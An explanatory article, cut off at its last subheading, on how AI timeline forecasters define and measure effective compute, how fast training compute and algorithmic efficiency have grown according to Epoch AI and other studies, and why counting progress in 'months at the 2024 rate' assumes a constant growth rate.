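# Effective Compute Growth and Month-Based Scales in AI Timeline Forecasts

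## What is effective compute, and why do forecasters use it?

Effective compute measures how far AI development has advanced. It combines the computation used to train a model and the quality of the training methods into one quantity of computation. Forecasters use it to predict AI timelines (the dates at which AI systems will reach given levels of ability). They estimate how much more effective compute a milestone needs and how fast effective compute grows, then divide the first by the second to get the time remaining.

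Some forecasters count that distance in months. The best-known example comes from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems overtake humans within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied the scenario, gives the gaps between then-current AI and the milestone it forecasts in months of progress at the 2024 rate. A month on that scale is an amount of progress, and it takes a calendar month only while progress continues at the 2024 rate.

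### The definition

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Training compute alone misses a good deal of AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less training compute, or better performance with the same amount. Researchers usually measure it by holding performance fixed and tracking how much training compute is needed. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) equates the algorithmic efficiency of training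 with the compute budget required for a given level of performance.

Effective compute is the product of the two:

**E = C × A**

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain since some reference date, on which A equals 1. Suppose the reference date is 2020, and that developers in 2025 can get the same performance with a tenth of the FLOP. Then A is 10, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2020 values, rather as an economist might restate a wage in 2020 dollars. (The tenfold gain is Tom Davidson's illustration, from his 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.)

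So E is the number of FLOP that someone limited to the reference date's methods would have needed to get the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it similarly, as the increase in raw computation that would reach the same performance "without any algorithmic innovation". Developers almost never do this larger run with the older methods, so A has to be estimated, even though C can in principle be counted.

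The reference date matters little for forecasting because moving it multiplies every value of E by the same number and doesn't change the growth rate. The choice of what to include in A matters more. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that his group's multiplier covers more efficient use of data as well as better algorithms. Other writers differ on whether to include the gains that developers get after the main training run by teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length.

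### Factors, doublings and orders of magnitude

C and A multiply because developers can run more operations and also get more out of each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in training compute at about 4.5x a year and growth in training efficiency at about 3x a year, so effective compute grows about 4.5 × 3 = 13.5x a year.

Multiplying growth rates gets tiresome over many years, so forecasters take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

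**log E = log C + log A**

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, or one unit on a base-ten logarithmic scale. Growth of 4.5x is 0.65 OOMs and growth of 3x is 0.48 OOMs, so effective compute in this example grows by 1.13 OOMs a year.

Authors report the same kind of growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of OOMs, so readers have to convert the figures to compare them. The number of OOMs a year is the base-ten logarithm of the yearly factor. The doubling time in months is about 3.6 divided by the number of OOMs a year.

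| Growth per year | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 0.23 | 16 months | 53 months |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4.5x | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 13.5x | 1.13 | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| 20x | 1.30 | 2.8 months | 9 months |

Yearly growth factors can mislead because forecasters use a logarithmic scale. On that scale, growth of 20x a year is only 30% faster than growth of 10x, so a milestone that takes ten years at 10x a year takes a bit under eight at 20x.

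The logarithm is also why so many charts in this field show straight lines. If effective compute E starts at E₀ and grows by the same factor g every year, then after t years E = E₀ × gᵗ, and log E = log E₀ + t × log g. Each year adds log g, so the graph of log E against time is a straight line with slope log g. If the line bends upwards, the yearly factor is rising.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, modelled the accuracy of image classifiers with an equation for the logarithm of effective compute. The equation has a constant, a term proportional to the number of years since 2012, and a term proportional to the logarithm of training compute. The years term represents algorithmic progress and has a single coefficient for the whole period, so the model assumes a constant rate of improvement. Fitting the equation gives the best constant rate, which is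 a useful average but cannot show whether algorithms improved faster in some years than in others.

### Where the idea came from

Forecasters have long used quantities of computation to predict AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, traces the practice to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Much later, forecasters began to express algorithmic efficiency as a number they could multiply by the amount of compute.

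In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. They trained these designs on the same collection of images and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had put the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They calculated the computation each design used by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in a pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to reach that accuracy. The most efficient design of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, equivalent to a halving every 16 months.

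They then combined this with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Their own measure of efficiency had risen 25-fold over those years (the 44-fold figure depends on a 2019 model). They multiplied the two to get 7.5 million, or about 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9 OOMs, and called this the growth in effective compute. They were comparing against 2012 models scaled up with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

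Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They suspected that 25 was too low, because their method measures gains only after some system has reached a given performance, and so misses whatever gains made AlexNet possible. They also declined to say whether any of the trends would continue, so forecasters had to make that assumption themselves.

Ajeya Cotra did so within months. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), forecast when somebody would be able and willing to pay to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides, and assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement over time. This is the same arithmetic as E = C × A. If training requires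 R with 2020 methods, it becomes possible once C reaches R/A, or equivalently once C × A reaches R. For the pace of algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on the AlexNet result but assumed something slower, because image classification is a narrow target that many researchers work on directly. The report's median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains in a guide to the report that the method is attractive because it replaces a vague question about when AI will transform the world with a concrete quantity in FLOP. The drawback is that the method assumes compute is the main bottleneck.

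Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy splits effective compute in the largest training run into three factors: software quality, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the dollars a developer spends. Effective compute grows at the sum of their growth rates. Davidson wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them, and guessed that the second needs about 4 OOMs more effective compute than the first. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, so the transition takes 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

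That 0.5 is an average. Growth in the simple version starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest run. Davidson's full model adds further bottlenecks, which raise the best guess to about 12 years. It then accounts for AI speeding up research and economic growth, which lowers the best guess to about 5. The estimates of 5, 8 and 12 years all assume a distance of 4 OOMs and differ only in how fast effective compute grows.

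Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* popularized this approach under the slogan "counting the OOMs". A typical count compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with GPT-4, which came out about four years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gap at 5 to 6 OOMs of effective training compute, or about 7 with the improvements that come after training. A gap of 5 to 6 OOMs implies growth of 1.25 to 1.5 OOMs a year, somewhat above the 1.13 implied by the paper's own trend figures. These rates don't necessarily conflict, since two famous models don't establish a trend, but the difference shows how wide a range of rates "roughly constant" can cover.

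### From the calendar to effective compute, and back

The AI 2027 forecasters also needed to estimate how capable an AI with a given amount of effective compute would be. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled humans take to do them. Lifland and Jurkovic took Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to have an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeds on average four times in five at tasks that take skilled humans 15 minutes.

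Their milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Specifically, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

METR made a simple forecast of the milestone by plotting time horizons against models' release dates and extending the line. AI Futures Project objects that this method leaves out changes in the inputs to AI development. On AXRP, Lifland said that investment, chip production and the hiring of researchers cannot keep growing at their recent pace for long, which would slow progress per year, while AI systems that help with AI research would speed it up. His group therefore puts the logarithm of effective compute on the horizontal axis instead of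 the release date. If a slump in investment halves the growth rate of effective compute, AI takes twice as long to move a given distance along that axis, but the relation between effective compute and time horizon can stay the same.

This seems to me a good reason to use the unit, but it makes counting the unit in months slightly odd.

Forecasters adopted effective compute to measure progress separately from calendar time, but a scale in months expresses that progress in units of time again. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the scale's months are amounts of progress. It causes problems when a model moves one month along the scale for every month of real time, because this assumes a constant growth rate.

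Forecasters do not expect effective compute to grow at the same rate every year. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) revises an earlier forecast that progress in 2026, in effective compute or something like it, would be a bit slower than in 2025. It instead forecasts that progress will be a decent amount faster than in 2025.

The same issue arises in a backcast, which runs a forecasting model backwards from the present to check whether it reproduces the past. A model with a fixed growth rate of 1.13 OOMs a year subtracts 5.65 OOMs of progress over five years. If developers actually achieved only 4 OOMs in that time, the model will show an AI of five years ago that is weaker than the real one, even if its relation between effective compute and ability is exactly right.

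The central question about month-based scales is whether a model can treat elapsed time as a measure of progress if effective compute has grown at a roughly constant rate. The answer depends on how much the growth rate has varied, how many years the model covers, and whether the forces that kept the rate steady in the past were also at work during those years.

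## How fast has training compute grown, and how steadily?

Training compute is easier to measure than the other factor of effective compute, because it is a count of operations. AI companies rarely publish that count, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the companies do disclose.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model predicts the token, and four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter to improve the prediction. This gives

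**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so C comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count towards N.

Companies have mostly stopped publishing N and D for their best models, which leaves the hardware:

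**C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some of the training run waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

A company that announces its chip count has given only part of the information needed to estimate training compute. If an outsider can narrow the running time to 2–4 months and utilisation to 30–50%, the highest estimate is still 3.3 times the lowest. If the company might also have used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles an H100's peak speed, the ratio is nearly seven. Utilisation is particularly hard to find out. Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 of the models in its study of why training compute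 has grown.

Errors of this size distort a long trend less than a short one. If the compute estimate for the last model is wrong by a factor of three, growth of 5x a year measured over ten years will look like 4.5x or 5.6x. Over two years it will look like 2.9x or 8.7x. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does not affect the growth rate.

### The growth rates, and what they are growth rates of

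Most figures for training compute growth come from Epoch AI's database. Epoch's fullest analysis uses models released up to May 2024 and gives several growth rates, depending on which models are included.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 0.61 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 0.72 |
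| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 0.62 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 0.98 |
| Largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 0.70 |

A model is "notable" if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or found significant use. The sample has 333 such models, many of them small. A model is "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and the "largest language models" are the equivalent group among language models.

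The 9.5x rate for notable language models is an outlier. In 2017, language models were trained with far less compute than the largest AI systems, but they caught up around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Part of that growth therefore came from a one-time shift of resources from other kinds of AI, and the rate fell to about 5x once the shift ended.

The estimated growth rate also depends on how frontier models are defined. Epoch AI had previously defined them by how far they stood above the average of their time, which gives 3.7x a year on the same data instead of 5.3x. The number of models included makes little difference by comparison, since taking the largest five or twenty instead of ten gives between 5.2x and 5.4x.

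Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of growth in training compute, and its estimate has changed little since. Its statistics page *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, growth of 6x a year leads to 7.6 times as much compute as growth of 4x a year.

To check whether a rate in this range fits real models, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between the two projections. This is weaker evidence than a match with a new model would be, because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the rates.

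A fairer test uses only the data a forecaster had in June 2020. Training compute was then growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates gives a range for GPT-4 of about 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range includes the correct value, but its top is more than eight times its bottom.

### Why training compute grew, and which causes have a ceiling

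Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured each of these for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by 1.69x a year, the length of the run by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale the number of chips accounts for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The three multiply to 3.6x, a little less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because each series has gaps for different models.)

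Longer runs have the clearest ceiling. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and has to choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins. Starting t years before the date gives the run t years of computation, but on hardware and methods that are t years old at the end. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year, the value of the run is proportional to

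**t × e^(−gt)**

which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.35x. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

Training runs for the largest language models have grown longer by about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If run length then stops growing and nothing compensates, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6x. Developers could compensate by buying more chips. They can also add new chips in the middle of a run, which softens the limit somewhat.

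The limit on the length of a training run also depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by 6x a year, the best run would last under six months, because developers would gain more by waiting for better methods than by starting a longer run earlier. Faster algorithmic progress can therefore slow the growth of training compute, the other factor in effective compute.

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate for training compute.

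Spending can't keep tripling every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. So far, the leading companies have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about 3x in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their combined computing power grew 4x a year from a 20% share while the world's stock grew 3x, they would have about 80% within five years.

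After that they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that continued growth of 4x a year would then require the world to more than double its investment annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The same mechanism slows growth in Davidson's model and is one reason Lifland expects training compute to grow more slowly from 2028.

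Some signs of the slower pace are already visible. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. But some companies are still well above the industry's rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts growth in compute spending in November 2026 at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

Chips should keep improving even if investment levels off, but not smoothly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Training compute therefore grows steadily only if several uneven trends happen to offset one another.

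### Did the trend break?

Epoch AI tested whether growth had been constant by fitting four curves to each sample. The first is simple exponential growth, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second is a line that changes slope once, which Epoch calls a "discrete acceleration" even when the slope falls. The third allows a sudden jump as well as a new slope. The fourth is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and training compute approaches infinity at a finite date.

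A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so the test has to penalise flexibility. Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion, which combines a measure of misfit with a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. Epoch also refitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of the data to check whether the best-scoring curve depended on a few AI models.

For notable models, simple exponential growth had the best score at 1,352 (lower is better), compared with 1,355 for hyperbolic growth, 1,358 for the change of slope and 1,361 for the jump. However, the jump scored better than simple growth in 46% of the resamples, the change of slope in 42% and hyperbolic growth in 24%. No alternative was robustly better, but Epoch AI says it cannot rule out an acceleration.

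The trend has held, as summaries of this result often say, but that is a weaker finding than it sounds. In the version with one change of slope, the 90% interval for the date of the change runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the interval for growth after it runs from 3.9x a year to more than 100,000x. The upper limit is implausibly high because, when the change falls near the end of the data, the models after it can barely determine a slope.

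The result is different for frontier models. Simple exponential growth scored 239, the change of slope 201 and the jump 195, and both alternatives beat simple exponential growth in every resample. Hyperbolic growth did worst, at 276. The break is a slowdown around 2018, after which frontier compute grew by about 4.2x a year. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Google DeepMind game-playing systems that used very large amounts of compute for their time. Including them makes the slowdown sharper, with growth falling to 3.3x a year.

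Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that before 2018 researchers were running experiments that were small for the hardware they had, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

The two samples can disagree because notable models range from small academic projects to the largest commercial runs, so they scatter widely around any trend line, which hides changes in slope. Frontier models lie much closer to their trend line. They are also the models that timeline forecasts are about, so the frontier result seems more relevant. It is evidence against a single constant growth rate since 2010 but is compatible with a roughly constant rate since 2018.

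Even the frontier test can miss recent or small changes. Epoch did not consider any break that left fewer than ten models on one side, so the test could not detect a change in the last few months of the data. Small changes are hard to detect because errors in the compute estimates can hide them. If growth rises from 4x to 5x a year, the largest models will be only 1.6 times the old trend after two years, and single estimates are often off by more than that. If growth instead halves from 0.7 to 0.35 OOMs a year, the largest models will be at about a fifth of the old trend after two years, which a dozen decent estimates ought to show.

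For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Measured in OOMs per year, the top of that interval is six times as fast as the bottom, so almost any recent growth rate would have been consistent with the trend continuing.

### Since GPT-4

Training compute has grown unevenly since GPT-4, and GPT-5 is the clearest example. Each earlier GPT generation used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its main training run to continue this trend. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

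The reason was a change in where compute improves models most. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to scale up post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that this let developers cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten for the same performance. In its example, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

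OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, and that competition from Anthropic's coding models gave it a reason not to wait. So C fell between two flagship models while performance on many useful tasks rose. In terms of E = C × A, a jump in A more than offset the fall in C.

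Developers can't keep making this kind of saving for long. Epoch cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and growth at that pace would then require multiplying the whole training budget. Epoch therefore expected training compute to return to its old trend, at least for a while.

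The GPT-5 comparison also depends heavily on what "training compute" includes, since it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run shrank. It is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

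A forecaster's estimate of the growth rate since GPT-4 depends heavily on which later model they compare with GPT-4.

| Later model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | under 6 × 10²⁵ | under 1.8x |
| Best internal model, on Lifland's figures | May 2025 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 4x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4x |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about 3x |

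The first row is based on a remark by Epoch AI that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The training compute of the largest models kept growing about 5x a year, but those models weren't always the best. This is awkward for AI 2027, which took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its starting point for time horizons, because the growth rate of the largest training runs does not describe how that model came about.

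Lifland avoided part of the problem by looking at the best model inside any company, released or not, and by counting GPT-4 from September 2022, some months before its release. The increase from 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 40-fold in 2.67 years, or 4x a year. But the 8 × 10²⁶ figure is an estimate from AI 2027's own compute forecast, and it is higher than the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4.

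The evidence for 2026 is thin. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 chips. This claim fits Epoch's expectation that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, but it gives a chip count, not a FLOP count. The New York Times has since put the training compute at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

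A training total of 10²⁷ operations is plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would reach that total in just under four months.

If the figure is right, training compute grew by about 3x a year between GPT-4 and Astra. At 5x a year, Astra would have used almost 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A threefold error in either direction would put growth anywhere from 2.2x to 4.2x a year, so this one model can't show that the trend has slowed to 3x, but it is evidence against 5x growth at OpenAI. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Lifland's, because if some company already had a model of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025, OpenAI's largest run sixteen months later was barely bigger.

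Apart from that press figure, there are no good public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI said in May that its data on such models are limited after early 2025, so its current growth rate of 5x a year mostly describes the years before that.

METR spent eleven weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause.

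## How fast have algorithms improved, and how is that measured?

If METR is right that faster scaling of training compute didn't speed up progress in Anthropic's models, then A, the other factor in effective compute, must have grown faster. Researchers can only infer A by comparing models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of A's growth from 3x to 60x a year. Some of that spread is noise, and some comes from researchers using the same name for different quantities.

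### Two ways to measure an improvement

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and track how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls, as Hernandez and Brown did in their comparison with AlexNet.

The other approach holds training compute fixed and measures how much better newer models score. To express that improvement in terms of compute, researchers convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old methods to produce the same improvement.

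The two approaches agree under a simple assumption. Suppose a model's capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

**S = k × ln C + b**

Here k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln C, and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb, capability at fixed compute also rises by Δb. To reach the same capability as before, ln C can fall by Δb/k, which reduces the compute requirement by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The compute-equivalent gain is the same factor. If k is 0.17 and b rises by 0.3 in a year, both measures give e^1.76, or about 6x.

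They disagree when new methods change k as well as b, because large training runs then gain more than small ones. The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because developers could soon have reached it by scaling up the old methods. A hard target makes algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress, because the old methods might have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach it.

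The two trends may also differ because developers build the models behind them in different ways. The cheapest model to match an old score is usually a small, recent one, while the best model at a large budget is usually a company's flagship.

### A scaling law that improves with time

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on one of three standard text datasets, and about 231 of these had enough information to use. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

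They started from a known scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of the model and of its training data:

**L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β**

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. They shrink as N and D grow.

To add algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective versions that grow exponentially with the publication date Y:

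**N_eff = N × e^(r(Y − Y₀))** and **D_eff = D × e^(s(Y − Y₀))**

A billion-parameter model released after the reference year Y₀ counts as having more than a billion parameters. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Because N_eff and D_eff are multiplied, their growth rates, r and s, add, and algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every ln 2 / (r + s) years.

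Ho and colleagues calculate r indirectly. They estimate how much the error falls each year at a given model size, then divide that by α, which measures how much the error falls with size. If α is too low, the same yearly improvement will look like a bigger saving in parameters. As with k above, any mistake in estimating the effect of scaling therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

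They tried around 90 versions of the equation and judged each by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. The preferred version has separate values of p and q for each collection of text, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out data.

The result is a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.4x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, roughly 2x to 6x. The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months assumes that the equation is correct. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or growth of 1.6x to 256x a year.

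The preferred model also assumes a constant rate, as Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image classifiers did, so its fit can't be evidence that the rate was constant. Ho and colleagues separately tested a model in which the rate could change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Estimated progress was faster after the cut-off in every case, but only the 2017 cut-off made a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they describe the test as statistically under-powered, and it could easily have missed a moderate one.

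Using the date to represent algorithmic progress creates two further problems. Developers scaled up and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Extrapolating the trend also implies that algorithms in 2014 needed 22,000 times as much compute as those in 2023 to reach the same performance, but the data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000 times.

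The equation also treats every developer as equally good on a given date, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho, who was the first author of the 2024 study, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A newer study partly addresses the objection. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and estimated a separate efficiency for each major developer. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers amounted to 7.5x between the first period in their data (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025).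 The midpoints of those periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year. On a mathematics benchmark the gain was 11x, or a bit over 4x a year.

The estimate of around 3x a year also holds for newer models and a different measure of performance, but it excludes progress that only one developer made.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The best modern models approach full marks on a benchmark within a year or two, after which it is no longer useful for comparing them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best predicted the scores. Two models that share no benchmark can then be compared through the scores of other models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the resulting scale and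 GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They then used the equation S = k × ln C + b. To find k, they needed models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an algorithmic improvement of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

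The range around that estimate is 1x to 50x, mostly because k is so uncertain. They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama 2 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| k from the first Llama | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20x | 7x to 50x |
| k from the average of the three (main estimate) | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
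| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Compute needed at fixed capability, read off directly | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |

The three Llama families give values of k between 0.12 and 0.20. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, this small difference changes the estimate from 4x to 20x. Using every model with known compute avoids relying on twelve Llama models, but introduces a bias. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the slope attributed to compute also includes some of the gains from better methods.

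Ho and colleagues also measured the gain at fixed compute directly and found a median of 0.4 units of capability a year. With k at 0.168, this converts to about 11x a year, close to the 10x median at fixed capability. However, the individual comparisons behind each median vary widely. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or over 200 million-fold, a year.

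### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

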